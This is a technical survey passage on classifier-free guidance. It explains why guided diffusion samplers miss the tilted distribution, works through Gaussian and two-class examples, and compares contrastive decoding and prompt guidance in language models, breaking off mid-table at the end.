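A guided sampler generally misses the tilted distribution even if its network has learned both scores exactly and its steps are infinitely small. At each noise level t, the guided score is the score of $p_t(x|c)^{\gamma}\,p_t(x)^{1-\gamma}$, where $p_t$ denotes the distribution of noisy images at that level. This product is the tilted distribution at zero noise, but the sampler starts from pure noise and passes through every level in between. DDPM and DDIM reach a given distribution if they follow the scores of that distribution with noise added. To reach the tilted distribution, they would need scores computed by tilting first and then adding noise, but guidance tilts distributions that are already noisy, which generally gives different scores.

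### Why the order matters

The probability that a noisy image has the label c is the average of p(c|x) over clean images x, weighted by the probability of each x given the noisy image. Guidance raises this average to the power γ, but the correct procedure would raise p(c|x) to the power γ for each clean image before averaging.

The guidance factor and the correct factor can rank noisy images differently. Suppose one noisy image is equally likely to come from a clean image with p(c|x) = 1 or from one with p(c|x) = 0.2, while every clean image that could have produced a second noisy image has p(c|x) = 0.7. At γ = 3, guidance gives the first a factor of 0.6³ = 0.216 and the second 0.7³ = 0.343, so it ranks the second higher. The correct factors are (1 + 0.2³)/2 = 0.504 and 0.343, which rank the first higher. Guidance therefore steers samples away from noisy images whose label is still uncertain,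 including some that could have become the best examples of the class.

Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance*, derive the correction that turns the guided score into the score of the tilted distribution with noise added. It adds γ − 1 times the gradient of a Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL divergence, between two distributions over the clean image given the noisy one, with and without the label. They describe this term as a repulsive force because samples crowd together without it. The term shrinks in proportion to the noise variance as the noise disappears, so guided scores are nearly right at the end of sampling but can be badly wrong earlier.

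Moufad and colleagues use a Gaussian example to show that guided scores are not the correct scores for any other target either. The pair of Gaussians from the previous section, with variance 1 for p(x|c) and 2 for p(x), shows the same thing. Adding noise of variance t raises these variances to 1 + t and 2 + t, and the guided score is then the score of a Gaussian with variance 1/(γ/(1 + t) + (1 − γ)/(2 + t)). At γ = 3, this variance is 0.5 without noise and 1.2 at t = 1. Because noise of variance 1 adds 1 to a target's variance, a target that matched the guided scores would need a variance of 0.5 to match at t = 0 and 0.2 to match at t = 1, so no such target exists.

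### The distributions that DDPM and DDIM reach

Bradley and Nakkiran solved this Gaussian case exactly. The guided score is proportional to x, so DDIM only rescales the sample as the noise variance t falls, keeping it proportional to $\sqrt{(1+t)^{\gamma}(2+t)^{1-\gamma}}$. A sample that starts with a very large variance T ends with variance $2^{1-\gamma}$. DDPM adds fresh noise at each step and ends with variance $(2-2^{2-2\gamma})/(2\gamma-1)$. The tilted distribution has variance $2/(\gamma+1)$.

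| γ | Tilted distribution | Guided DDPM | Guided DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 7.5 | 0.235 | 0.143 | 0.011 |

With guidance, DDPM and DDIM produce different distributions from the same scores, and both are narrower than the tilted distribution. For large γ, the variance under DDPM is about half that of the tilted distribution. (Bradley and Nakkiran write "about twice", but their formulas give half.) The variance under DDIM falls exponentially as γ grows.

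All the distributions in this example are Gaussians centred at zero, so each sampler's output is the tilted distribution for a weight other than γ. For DDIM, that weight is $2^{\gamma}-1$, which is 7 when γ = 3 and about 180 when γ = 7.5. For DDPM, the corresponding weights are about 4.2 and 13. In this case, guidance does solve the reward problem of the previous section, but with a much weaker KL penalty than γ implies.

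Bradley and Nakkiran also explain why DDPM overshoots by this much. In the continuous-time limit, the score term in DDPM is twice as large as in DDIM, and one can split the guided version of it into two halves:

$$\gamma s_c + (1-\gamma)s_u = \tfrac12 s_c + \tfrac12\big[(2\gamma-1)s_c + (2-2\gamma)s_u\big],$$

where $s_c$ and $s_u$ are the conditional and unconditional scores. The first half is an ordinary DDIM step towards p(x|c). The second half, together with DDPM's fresh noise, is a step of Langevin dynamics on the tilted noisy distribution, but with the weight 2γ − 1 instead of γ. Guided DDPM therefore alternates between removing noise under the plain conditional model and correcting the sample towards a more strongly tilted distribution. At γ = 7.5 the correction uses a weight of 14, for which the tilted Gaussian has a variance of 0.133, close to the 0.143 that DDPM reaches. The match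 is not exact because one small Langevin step per noise level leaves the sample short of that distribution.

As a check, they ran both procedures on Stable Diffusion XL, an open text-to-image model. Guided DDPM with 200 steps and the alternating procedure with 100 pairs of steps produced images that looked about equally guided. Their theorem does not cover guided DDIM, which is more common in practice. They note that guided DDPM and DDIM often behave alike on real models even though they differ greatly in theory, and leave the reason open. In simulations with three clusters in a row at γ = 3, the two samplers became more similar when the clusters were wider and overlapped more, which may partly explain why they behave alike on real models.

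### Overshooting the class

The Gaussians above share a centre, so guidance can only change their width. Bradley and Nakkiran's second example has two equally common classes centred at −μ and +μ, each with variance 1. If the classes are far apart, p(c|x) is already close to 1 for nearly every point in class c. Raising it to a power barely changes it, so the tilted distribution is almost identical to p(x|c) at every γ above 1. Yet when they drew samples using exact scores, guided DDPM and guided DDIM both shifted the centre of the class, and DDIM also made the distribution lopsided.

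The shift comes from high noise levels, where the classes still overlap. With centres at ±3 and added noise of variance 24, a point at +3 has only a 67% probability of belonging to the right-hand class. Moving it further right raises this probability, so guidance pushes it outwards, whereas plain conditional sampling would leave it where it is.

Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, rewrote the equation for the deterministic sampler in a form that makes this push explicit. For classes centred at −1 and +1 with variance 1, it simplifies to

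$$\frac{dx}{ds} = 1 + 2(\gamma-1)\,P(\text{other class}\mid x,s), \qquad P = \frac{1}{1+e^{2sx}},$$

where s is the factor that multiplies the clean image in the noisy one, rising from 0 in pure noise to 1 at the end. At γ = 1, every sample moves right by exactly 1, which turns the starting noise into the correct class distribution. Guidance adds speed in proportion to the probability that the sample belongs to the other class.

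Solving this equation numerically for the median sample gives about 2.0 at γ = 3 and 3.1 at γ = 7.5. The median of the real class is 1, and the tilted distribution has medians of about 1.4 and 1.7 at the same two values of γ. At γ = 7.5, half of the guided samples lie above the guided median of 3.1, but less than 2% of the real class does. The middle 68% of guided samples fall between about 2.7 and 3.7, a narrower range than the 0 to 2 of the real class. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that for large enough γ, nearly all samples in this example exceed √(γ − 1). The peak of the tilted distribution rises much more slowly, roughly as half the logarithm of γ.

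Their main result concerns classes that do not overlap at all, such as two separate shapes in a plane, each filled evenly. Here the tilted distribution is exactly p(x|c) at every weight, since p(c|x) is 1 everywhere in the class. In their simulation, raising the weight nevertheless crowded the samples against the edge of the shape farthest from the other class. In one dimension the process has two phases:

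1. At high noise, the sample might still belong to either class, so guidance drives it towards the right class and past its far end.
2. As the noise falls, the sample comes back. By the time it reaches the far end of the class, little noise remains and it can hardly move further, so it stays near that edge.

The proof assumes exact scores, the deterministic sampler and two equally common classes on mirror-image intervals, with densities that differ by at most a fixed factor. It also needs enormous weights, because one of its conditions holds only if the logarithm of γ − 1 is above 9,000, which gives γ more than 3,900 digits. Such constants are usually far from the best possible, but the theorem does not cover the weights that people use. The evidence for those weights is the simulations and the Gaussian calculation above.

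Maximizing log p(c|x) on finished images does not explain why guided samples concentrate at the edge of the class. In this example, log p(c|x) is already at its maximum of zero everywhere in the class, so moving to the edge cannot raise it. The sampler moves there because it follows the gradients of log p(c|x) for noisy images, which still point away from the other class.

### Errors in the scores

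The detour past the class also makes guidance sensitive to errors in the network. The training loss measures score errors mostly where noisy training images lie, so a network can have a small average error and still be wrong in regions far from those images. Strong guidance takes the sampler into those regions, which an unguided sampler rarely enters, and a wrong score there can keep it from coming back.

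Chidambaram and colleagues prove that for any average squared error ε, however small, there are two classes and a pair of slightly wrong scores for which a large enough guidance weight sends almost every sample outside the data. As the error shrinks, the weight in their theorem grows only as the square root of log log(1/ε), ignoring constants and smaller factors. That square root is 1.2 for an error of 10⁻² and 2.3 for an error of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. This is a worst case, with errors chosen to do the most damage, and a real network's errors may be milder. But because the result holds even for infinitely small steps, it offers an explanation for distorted images at high weights that doesn't depend on coarse steps.

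Based on this picture, Chidambaram and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb of using the largest guidance weight at which samples do not leave the region of the data and then return.

### Confidence and variety

Where classes overlap, guidance reliably raises p(c|x), the probability that a sample belongs to the requested class. *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (Wu, Chen et al., 2024) compares guided and unguided runs on Gaussian mixtures with exact scores. Both runs start from the same noise and, for DDPM, use the same fresh noise at each step. The guided sample's p(c|x) was never lower than the unguided sample's at any point of the run. As γ grows, it approaches 1, and for DDIM the remaining gap shrinks at least as fast as log(γ − 1)/(γ − 1).

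The result requires all the classes to have the same round shape and, if there are more than two, centres that lie in nearly perpendicular directions from some common point. Random centres in a high-dimensional space usually satisfy the condition on directions. Wu and colleagues give an example that does not, in which three classes lie in a row and guidance is towards the middle one. When they increased the guidance weight in a DDIM sampler with finite steps, the samples at first moved towards the centre, but beyond a threshold that depended on the step size, the middle class split in two.

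They measured variety by differential entropy, which is higher when a distribution is more spread out. For DDIM, they proved that guided samples never have higher entropy than unguided samples when both start from the same distribution. This holds wherever the class centres lie, as long as the classes share a covariance. They proved no such result for DDPM. The theorem only compares guided sampling with unguided sampling, so it does not show that every increase in the guidance strength γ lowers the entropy further.

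The tilted distribution should also show higher confidence and lower entropy, so these results do not distinguish it from the distribution that guidance actually reaches. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Bu, 2026) compared the two directly on a pair of overlapping two-dimensional Gaussians. At γ = 5, the guided samples formed clouds that were too narrow, and some fell where the original data were rare. When Chen and colleagues matched the two distributions on the average of log p(c|x), the tilted distribution had the smaller KL divergence from the original data.

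The optimality result of the previous section implies that any distribution other than a tilted one does worse in this comparison. Guided sampling was still optimal for the Gaussians with a shared centre, though for a higher weight, but here it is not optimal for any weight. It raises the reward but moves further from the data than that increase requires.

### High dimensions

These examples have one or two dimensions, whereas an image has thousands of pixel values. Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues argue in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) that the errors disappear as the number of dimensions, d, grows. They assume exact scores and two equally common Gaussian classes of the same width, centred on opposite sides of the origin at a distance of √d from it, so the classes move apart as d increases.

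Under these assumptions, sampling has two phases. In the first, the noise is high enough that the sample could still end up in either class. In the second, its class is settled and only the details remain. The guidance term is proportional to the probability of the other class, so it is large in the first phase and practically zero in the second. It also acts only along the line between the two centres. In the limit of infinite d, guidance settles samples into the right class sooner but does not change their final distribution within it. The conference slides *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance* give the same account, in which guided paths rejoin the unguided ones just before the class is settled.

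When d is finite, some of the error remains. Pavasovic and colleagues find that the centre overshoots by a relative amount of order 1/√d and that the samples are less spread out than the class. In two-dimensional simulations, raising γ from 1 to 16 reduced the spread along the line between the centres from 1.01 to 0.76. With 200 dimensions, the spread fell only to 0.99 and the overshoot practically vanished.

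Their analysis and simulations use the random sampler, and its fresh noise matters. After guidance has faded, the random sampler still pulls samples towards the centre of the class, and new noise balances this pull. Over the long second phase, the pull erases any earlier overshoot. The deterministic sampler has no such mechanism. If the centres in the equation above are at ±μ instead of ±1, then x moves μ times as fast and P becomes 1/(1 + e^(2sμx)). Measuring progress by μs instead of s removes μ from the equation, so the only change is that the run lasts until μ instead of 1. Nearly all the guidance acts early, so the overshoot is almost the same at any distance. For the median sample, it is about one standard deviation of the class at γ = 3 and about two at γ = 7.5. As d grows, the overshoot becomes negligible compared with the distance between the classes but not compared with the width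 of the class, so more dimensions alone do not correct guided DDIM.

The assumption of well-separated classes is also strong, because captions rarely divide images into separate clusters. A photograph of people outdoors may or may not have the caption "beach", and such overlaps keep the guidance term from vanishing. When classes are well separated, the tilted distribution coincides with p(x|c), so the theorem cannot show which of the two guidance would recover if they differed. If image models met all the assumptions, raising γ would not change the distribution of finished pictures, but Ho and Salimans measured large changes in both FID and Inception Score.

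Pavasovic and colleagues found that in four real image models, the difference between the conditional and unconditional outputs first grew during sampling and then shrank, much as it does in their mixtures. But they rescaled each curve to run between 0 and 1, so the plots show when the difference is largest but not whether it becomes small enough to ignore.

### An exact formula for the deterministic sampler

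Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive the distribution that guided deterministic sampling produces without assuming Gaussian classes:

$$q_\gamma(x|c) \propto p(x|c)^{\gamma}\,p(x)^{1-\gamma}\,\exp\left(-\frac{\gamma(\gamma-1)}{2}\int g^2(t)\,\big\|\nabla\log p_t(X_t|c)-\nabla\log p_t(X_t)\big\|^2\,dt\right).$$

Here $X_t$ is the path along which the sampler arrives at x, and g²(t) is the rate at which the forward process adds noise. The first part is the tilted distribution. The exponential lowers the probability of x by an amount that grows with the squared difference between the conditional and unconditional scores, added up over all noise levels along the path. The correction disappears at γ = 1.

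The Gaussian example shows how large the correction can be. Both parts of the formula are Gaussian in shape here, so their precisions (inverse variances) add. At γ = 3, the tilted distribution contributes a precision of 2 and the path another 2, for a total of 4, which gives the variance of 0.25 in the table. At γ = 7.5, the tilted distribution contributes 4.25 and the path 86.3, about 95% of the total. In the example with separate classes, the tilted distribution is the same as p(x|c), so all of the crowding at the edge comes from the path.

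The formula assumes exact scores, smooth densities that are positive everywhere, and finite integrals. It stops at a very small noise level because scores can become infinite at zero noise. Jiang and Ma checked it on a toy model with known scores, where DDIM samples closely matched the prediction. It rarely gives a simple expression, since finding the probability of a single x requires following its whole path back to the noise. They mainly use it to design a weight that varies during sampling.

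It also allows a more exact statement of the reward that guided DDIM maximizes. Rewriting the formula with p(x|c) as the base gives p(x|c) multiplied by exp((γ − 1)r), with

$$r(x) = \log p(c|x) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\int g^2(t)\,\big\|\nabla\log p_t(X_t|c)-\nabla\log p_t(X_t)\big\|^2\,dt.$$

The first term is the reward from the previous section. The second depends on γ both directly and through the path $X_t$, so the full reward generally changes with the weight, unlike the reward for the tilted distribution. One can still describe the output as the solution to a reward problem, but the reward is no longer a fixed quantity that the model learned in training.

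### Samplers that aim at the tilted distribution

Bradley and Nakkiran's decomposition suggests reaching the tilted distribution by taking many Langevin steps at each noise level, using the weight γ itself. With enough small steps, the samples settle into the tilted noisy distribution at every level and finally into the tilted distribution. On Stable Diffusion XL, they found that more Langevin steps tended to improve the pictures, while a higher γ mainly made them follow the prompt more closely. More steps also made the guidance look stronger, which they attribute to the ordinary procedure's single step being too short to reach its target. Each additional step requires two more runs of the network, and they present the procedure as a way to understand guidance, not as a practical sampler.

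Moufad and colleagues use guidance only at low noise, where their missing term is negligible. Their Gibbs-like sampler works as follows:

1. Generate an image with no guidance or with a small weight.
2. Add a moderate amount of noise to it.
3. Remove that noise with guided DDIM at the full weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

If step 3 used the exact scores of the noised tilted distribution, repeating the loop indefinitely would produce samples from the tilted distribution. Step 3 uses the guided scores instead, so the loop only approximates that distribution, and the approximation improves as the added noise gets smaller. Moufad and colleagues report clear gains over ordinary guidance in the quality and variety of ImageNet images and sounds generated from text.

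Those gains do not show that the sampler reaches its target, and part of the variety may come from not reaching it. A small amount of noise lets the sampler refine an image but seldom lets it change what the image shows. In the earlier example with three kinds of beach picture, the tilted distribution at γ = 3 consists of 83% sandcastles. If the first step draws sandcastles 10% of the time and a few rounds of light noise cannot turn a picture of people into a picture of a sandcastle, the final share will stay near 10%. The sampler would then be closer to the data than the tilted distribution is. More noise in each round would make it easier for an image to change from one kind to another, but the guided scores would be less accurate.

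Another approach keeps the guided sampler and corrects its output with weights. Jiang and Ma's formula implies that weighting each DDIM sample by the inverse of the exponential factor would recover the tilted distribution. Applying the weights only at the end works poorly. In the Gaussian example at γ = 3, the tilted distribution has twice the variance of the DDIM samples, so the weights have infinite variance and a few samples in the tails would dominate any average. Feynman–Kac correctors, which Jiang and Ma credit to Skreta and colleagues, instead run a group of samples together and update their weights throughout the process, copying samples with high weights and dropping those with low weights. With exact scores, the result approaches the intended distribution as the group grows. The method requires computation for the whole group, and many of the final images may descend from the same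 few samples.

Chen and colleagues leave the sampler unchanged and learn a separate guidance weight for each step, choosing the weights to reduce the KL divergence from the guided samples to the tilted distribution. On ImageNet and a standard set of captioned photographs, they report that the learned weights matched or improved on a constant weight's trade-off between following the condition and covering the data. The learned weights bring the output closer to the tilted distribution but generally can't make it match, because each step has only one weight, shared by all images.

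## Contrastive decoding and guidance in language models

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so a sampler can combine two predictions exactly, without the scores and small steps that diffusion uses. The methods differ in the reference model whose predictions they push away from. Contrastive decoding uses a smaller language model, and guidance for text uses the model being sampled, without its prompt.

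### Expert minus amateur

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, wanted to generate long, readable continuations of a short prompt. Searching for the most probable text produces repetition, while sampling tends to drift off topic. They argue that both faults are worse in smaller models. Their measurements support this for repetition. When GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) always takes the most probable token, 71% of its 4-grams (runs of four tokens) are repeats, compared with 40% for the much larger GPT-3 Davinci. The evidence that smaller models drift more is weaker, because text sampled from the two models stays about equally close to its prompt.

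If small models have more of the bad habits, what a small model prefers can reveal which preferences of a large model to distrust. Contrastive decoding therefore gives a text x the reward

$$\log p_{\text{expert}}(x) - \log p_{\text{amateur}}(x),$$

where the expert is the larger model, the amateur is the smaller one, and both continue the same prompt. The paper's subtitle is "Open-ended Text Generation as Optimization", and the method does search for a maximum instead of drawing samples. At each position it works as follows:

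1. Run the expert and the amateur on the text so far.
2. Discard every token whose expert probability is less than α times that of the expert's most probable token. Li and colleagues set α to 0.1.
3. Give each remaining token the difference between its two log-probabilities.
4. Add this difference to the text's running total, and keep the five partial texts with the highest totals (a beam search).

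An example with four tokens shows why the method needs the cut-off in step 2. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is":

| Next token | Expert | Amateur | Ratio | Log difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.71 | −0.34 |
| Canberra | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 1.39 |
| a | 0.0999 | 0.199999 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| qzx | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 100 | 4.61 |

The expert gives its highest probability to Sydney, the wrong answer. Canberra scores higher than Sydney on the difference because the amateur gives Canberra a much lower probability than the expert does. The meaningless token "qzx" scores higher still, although both models give it a probability near zero, because the amateur's probability is a hundred times lower than the expert's. The cut-off of 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05 removes "qzx" and leaves Canberra with the highest score.

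The same thing happens with real models. In one example from Li and colleagues, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the expert and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the amateur. Its log-probability difference of about 10.6 was the highest of any token.

The cut-off also prevents contrastive decoding from rejecting a good token because both models give it a high probability. Once a text contains the first half of "unicorn", both models give the second half a probability of about 0.99, so the difference is only 0.0006 and many bad tokens would score higher. With α = 0.1, however, once the expert gives one token a probability above 10/11, or about 91%, no other token can pass the cut-off and the amateur has no influence on the choice.

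### The difference as a very large guidance weight

With a guidance weight, the general form of the rule is

$$\gamma\log p_{\text{expert}} - (\gamma-1)\log p_{\text{amateur}} = \log p_{\text{expert}} + (\gamma-1)\left(\log p_{\text{expert}} - \log p_{\text{amateur}}\right).$$

At γ = 1 the right-hand side depends only on the expert. For larger γ, dividing it by γ − 1 doesn't change which token scores highest, and gives the bare difference plus log p(expert)/(γ − 1). The extra term vanishes as γ grows, leaving only the bare difference. In that limit, the expert's probabilities affect the choice of token only through the difference and the cut-off.

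Without the cut-off, the tilted distribution in the example gives Canberra a probability of 79% and "qzx" 0.5% at γ = 2. At γ = 3, the probabilities are 83% and 13%. At γ = 5, "qzx" has 99%.

In image guidance with exact densities, the ratio of the conditional to the unconditional density is at most 1/p(c), because the unconditional distribution includes the conditional one. The ratio in contrastive decoding has no such bound, since the expert's distribution is not a component of the amateur's. The method therefore needs the cut-off to exclude tokens that have a high ratio but are improbable under the expert.

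The reward can still be interpreted as an implicit classifier. If a fair coin decides which of the two models writes a text, the difference in log-probabilities is the log-odds that the expert wrote it. Li and colleagues make the same point in terms of mutual information: the search looks for the text that is easiest to attribute to the expert. That text need not be typical of the expert's output.

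### Experiments and ablations

Li and colleagues took the first 32 words of news reports, Wikipedia articles and stories and generated 256 more tokens for each. They paired GPT-2 XL with GPT-2 small, which has about 100 million parameters, and OPT-13B with OPT-125M, which have 13 billion and 125 million. The main baseline was nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Their MAUVE scores (similarity to human text, at most 1) were as follows:

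| Expert and method | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, most probable token | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 XL, nucleus sampling | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| GPT-2 XL, contrastive decoding | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| OPT-13B, most probable token | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| OPT-13B, nucleus sampling | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| OPT-13B, contrastive decoding | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

About twenty crowd workers who had passed a qualification round also compared pairs of continuations. On average, they preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency. For stories by GPT-2 XL, however, they found nucleus sampling more fluent in 49% of pairs and contrastive decoding more fluent in 40%.

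In this setting, MAUVE does not measure variety for a single prompt. Beam search always returns the same continuation for a given prompt, but MAUVE pools one continuation from each of many prompts, so all the variety it measures can come from the prompts.

The advantage in MAUVE also depends on search. When Li and colleagues instead sampled each allowed token with probability proportional to its ratio, MAUVE for GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia fell from 0.92 to 0.85, slightly below nucleus sampling. Across three experts and three kinds of text, the sampled version scored below nucleus sampling in six of nine cases.

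The other ablations test the idea that the amateur reveals the expert's faults:

- **Identical models.** Using one model in both roles gave highly repetitive text. With the same context and temperature, the difference is zero for every token, so it can't distinguish good tokens from bad ones.
- **Model sizes.** Within each model family, results improved as the gap in size widened, and the best pair was the largest expert with the smallest amateur. An amateur larger than the expert made the text worse.
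- **A trigram amateur.** A model that predicts each token from only the two before it gave a MAUVE score of 0.73. Li and colleagues explain that such a crude model makes too many mistakes that the expert doesn't share.
- **No cut-off.** MAUVE fell to 0.01. The output hardly ever repeated itself, but it was not readable text.

In the main experiments, the amateur model also received only the last token of the prompt, so the method favored tokens that depend on the rest of the prompt. Giving the amateur the full prompt slightly reduced coherence and fluency.

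The reward, which is the expert's log-probability minus the amateur's, mostly distinguishes repetitive text from other text. On Wikipedia text, Li and colleagues found that repetitive output had an average log-probability of −0.79 per token under the expert, against −3.20 for human text and −2.93 for sampled text, so maximizing probability favours repetition. The average reward is only slightly higher for human text (0.62 per token) than for sampled text (0.59), but much lower for repetitive text (0.21). For text drawn exactly from the expert, the expected reward is the KL divergence of the expert from the amateur. Maximizing the reward means searching for text that scores above that value, and these averages give little reason to think that such text is more human.

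The method also helps only when the expert has faults to remove. In summarization, the most probable outputs are already good, and Li and colleagues got worse summaries using a small summarization model as the amateur than using no amateur. O'Brien and Lewis later extended the method from open-ended text to reasoning problems in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023).

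### When MAUVE and readers disagree

*An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compared contrastive decoding with contrastive search, a method Su had co-developed. Contrastive search uses one language model. It takes the few most probable next tokens and ranks them by probability minus a penalty, which is high when the model's internal representation of a token is close to that of an earlier token in the text.

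Contrastive search and contrastive decoding both used GPT-2 XL, and Su and Xu took the contrastive decoding texts from Li and colleagues' public files. Contrastive decoding scored higher on MAUVE, with 92% on news, 91% on Wikipedia and 93% on stories, against 84%, 78% and 85% for contrastive search. Four paid graders then compared pairs of texts for 150 prompts and chose the text in each pair that seemed more likely to be written by a human. They chose contrastive search in 65% to 68.5% of pairs and contrastive decoding in 29.5% to 33%.

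Su and Xu conclude that MAUVE does not accurately reflect human preferences. That is a fair warning against using it to measure quality, but the two results don't contradict each other, because the graders judged individual texts while MAUVE compares whole collections. A method that produces one convincing kind of article too often can still please every grader who sees only a single pair.

The two papers also measured "coherence" differently. Li and colleagues used the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the continuation, and contrastive decoding scored better than contrastive search. Su and Xu used the continuation's average log-probability under another language model, which reversed the ranking. Repetitive text gets the best scores on this second measure. On news, always taking the most probable token scored −0.47, against −1.39 for contrastive search and −2.16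 for contrastive decoding. The human comparison is therefore stronger evidence for contrastive search, although it used only four graders and one of the method's developers co-wrote the study.

### Extrapolating to a larger model

*Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding by Extrapolating the Probabilities of a Huge and Hypothetical LM* (Chang et al., 2024) interprets the method as a prediction of what a larger model would output. In the formula with γ, a token's score lies on a straight line through the amateur's log-probability at γ = 0 and the expert's at γ = 1. Values of γ above 1 continue along this line past the expert's log-probability.

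If log-probabilities changed linearly with the logarithm of model size, each γ would correspond to a specific size. OPT-13B is 104 times as large as OPT-125M, so γ = 1.5 would correspond to a model √104 times as large as the expert, with about 130 billion parameters, and γ = 2 to one with about 1.35 trillion. The bare difference between the two models' log-probabilities would correspond to an infinitely large model.

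This reading helps explain some of the ablations. Repetition decreases from GPT-2 XL to GPT-3 Davinci, so extending the trend should reduce it further. A trigram model is not a small version of a modern language model, so there is no reason to expect that extrapolating from one to the other would lead towards a better model.

But log-probabilities can't follow a straight line for long. Between amateur and expert, "qzx" rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The line takes it to one in a hundred at γ = 2 and to 1 at γ = 3, before rescaling. A good larger model would not continue that trend, which may be little more than noise at such low probabilities. Easy tokens have the opposite problem, because a correct token with a probability of 99% under both models has almost no room to rise, while a competitor can keep rising along its line until it becomes more likely than the correct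 token.

In the extrapolation view, γ is meant to move the distribution closer to human text, which a larger model generally fits better, whereas tilting moves it away from the expert by design. The same question, whether guidance moves the distribution closer to the data or only away from what the model learned, arises when image models use a weaker copy of themselves as the reference model.

### With and without the prompt

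Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, brought the image method to language models by treating the prompt as the condition c. At each position, the sampler runs the model on the text with the prompt and again without it, and combines the results:

$$\log \hat p(w_i) = \log p(w_i|w_{<i}) + \gamma\left[\log p(w_i|w_{<i},c) - \log p(w_i|w_{<i})\right] + \text{constant},$$

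where $w_{<i}$ is the output so far and the constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Image models need special training with missing labels, but language models learn from stretches of text that can begin almost anywhere, so they can already continue a text whose beginning is missing. Li and colleagues had noted the extreme version, in which one model plays both roles and the amateur sees less of the context. It amounts to a 2016 method for making chatbot replies depend more on the conversation.

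Sanchez and colleagues tested models from three families on standard benchmarks at γ = 1.5. Guidance helped on most of them, but not all. The percentages of correct answers for LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, were:

| Benchmark | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 73.6 | 81.3 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 66.3 | 75.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 73.0 | 76.9 |
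| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 73.1 | 71.8 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 56.0 | 52.7 |

The LAMBADA result was higher than the 77.9% scored by PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, and was the best zero-shot result at the time. The researchers found the drop in performance on WinoGrande in every model they tested and could not explain it.

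They also compared guided models with unguided models of twice the size, since guidance doubles the computation. They found no statistically significant difference on five of nine tasks. Guidance did better on two of the other four, and the larger model did better on the remaining two. They conclude that guidance generally helps as much as doubling the model's size, but failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that the two methods perform equally well.

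Larger guidance weights make results worse. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, a model with 350 million parameters solved 11.0% of problems on the first try at γ = 1, 11.8% at γ = 1.1 and 8.6% at γ = 2. With a hundred tries per problem, guidance lowered the share solved at every weight, from 22.0% at γ = 1 to 20.1% at γ = 1.1 and 17.6% at γ = 2. Many hard problems had a small chance of being solved without guidance and none with it, so more tries no longer helped. On arithmetic problems solved step by step, guidance made more outputs end in a readable answer. Accuracy rose at low weights but fell at high weights, even though the answers remained readable.

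In another experiment, Sanchez and colleagues used a different reference, the chatbot's output under a default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message). They changed the prompt to ask for, say, a sad or enthusiastic response, and steered the output away from the reference. This isolates the effect of the changed words. In a blind comparison with 611 votes, people judged the guided answer better at following the changed instruction 75% of the time at γ = 3, the best weight. The votes were spread over several weights, so the 75% rests on only a fraction of them. The guided answer stayed about as relevant to the user's question up to γ = 3, but became less relevant from γ = 4.

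### Entropy and changes in order

Sanchez and colleagues tested Falcon-7B on about 33,000 prompts and found that guidance reduced the average entropy of the next-token distribution from 5.4 to 4.7. If these values are in nats, the reduction is equivalent to going from about 220 equally likely tokens to about 110.

The formula alone doesn't imply this reduction. In the earlier example with three kinds of beach picture, the entropy rises from 0.90 nats at γ = 1 to 1.08 at γ = 2, because the rare sandcastles become about as probable as the other pictures, and falls to 0.57 only at γ = 3. Lower entropy in text is therefore a finding about language models and their prompts, probably because the tokens a prompt makes more probable are often already the most probable ones.

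Guidance and low temperature both reduce entropy, but only guidance changes the order of the tokens. Sanchez and colleagues compared the sets of most probable tokens that make up 90% of the probability with and without guidance, and only about half of the tokens in the guided set also appeared in the ordinary one. With the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France", guidance made words connected with dragons and Paris more likely, and unrelated places and dates less likely. The guided model had about the same entropy as a version of Falcon fine-tuned to follow instructions, but largely favoured different tokens, so guidance does not simply reproduce the effect of that training.

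### Tilting tokens and tilting texts

Like low temperature, guidance applied token by token doesn't produce the distribution that the same rule defines for whole texts. Let $Z_i$ be the number that rescales the probabilities at position i. Multiplying the rescaled probabilities of all tokens in a text w gives

$$\hat p(w|c) = \frac{p(w|c)^{\gamma}\,p(w)^{1-\gamma}}{\prod_i Z_i(w_{<i})}.$$

The numerator is the text-level tilt. Sanchez and colleagues treat the two sides as proportional, but that would require the denominator to be the same for every text. It varies because each $Z_i$ depends on the tokens already chosen.

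Suppose a prompt asks for a story about a dragon. With or without it, the first word is "A" half the time and "Yesterday" half the time. After "A", the next word is "dragon" or "dog". These are equally likely with the prompt, but without it "dragon" has a probability of only 10%. After "Yesterday", the prompt makes no difference. At γ = 3 the results are:

| Text begins | Plain sampling | Token-level tilt | Text-level tilt |
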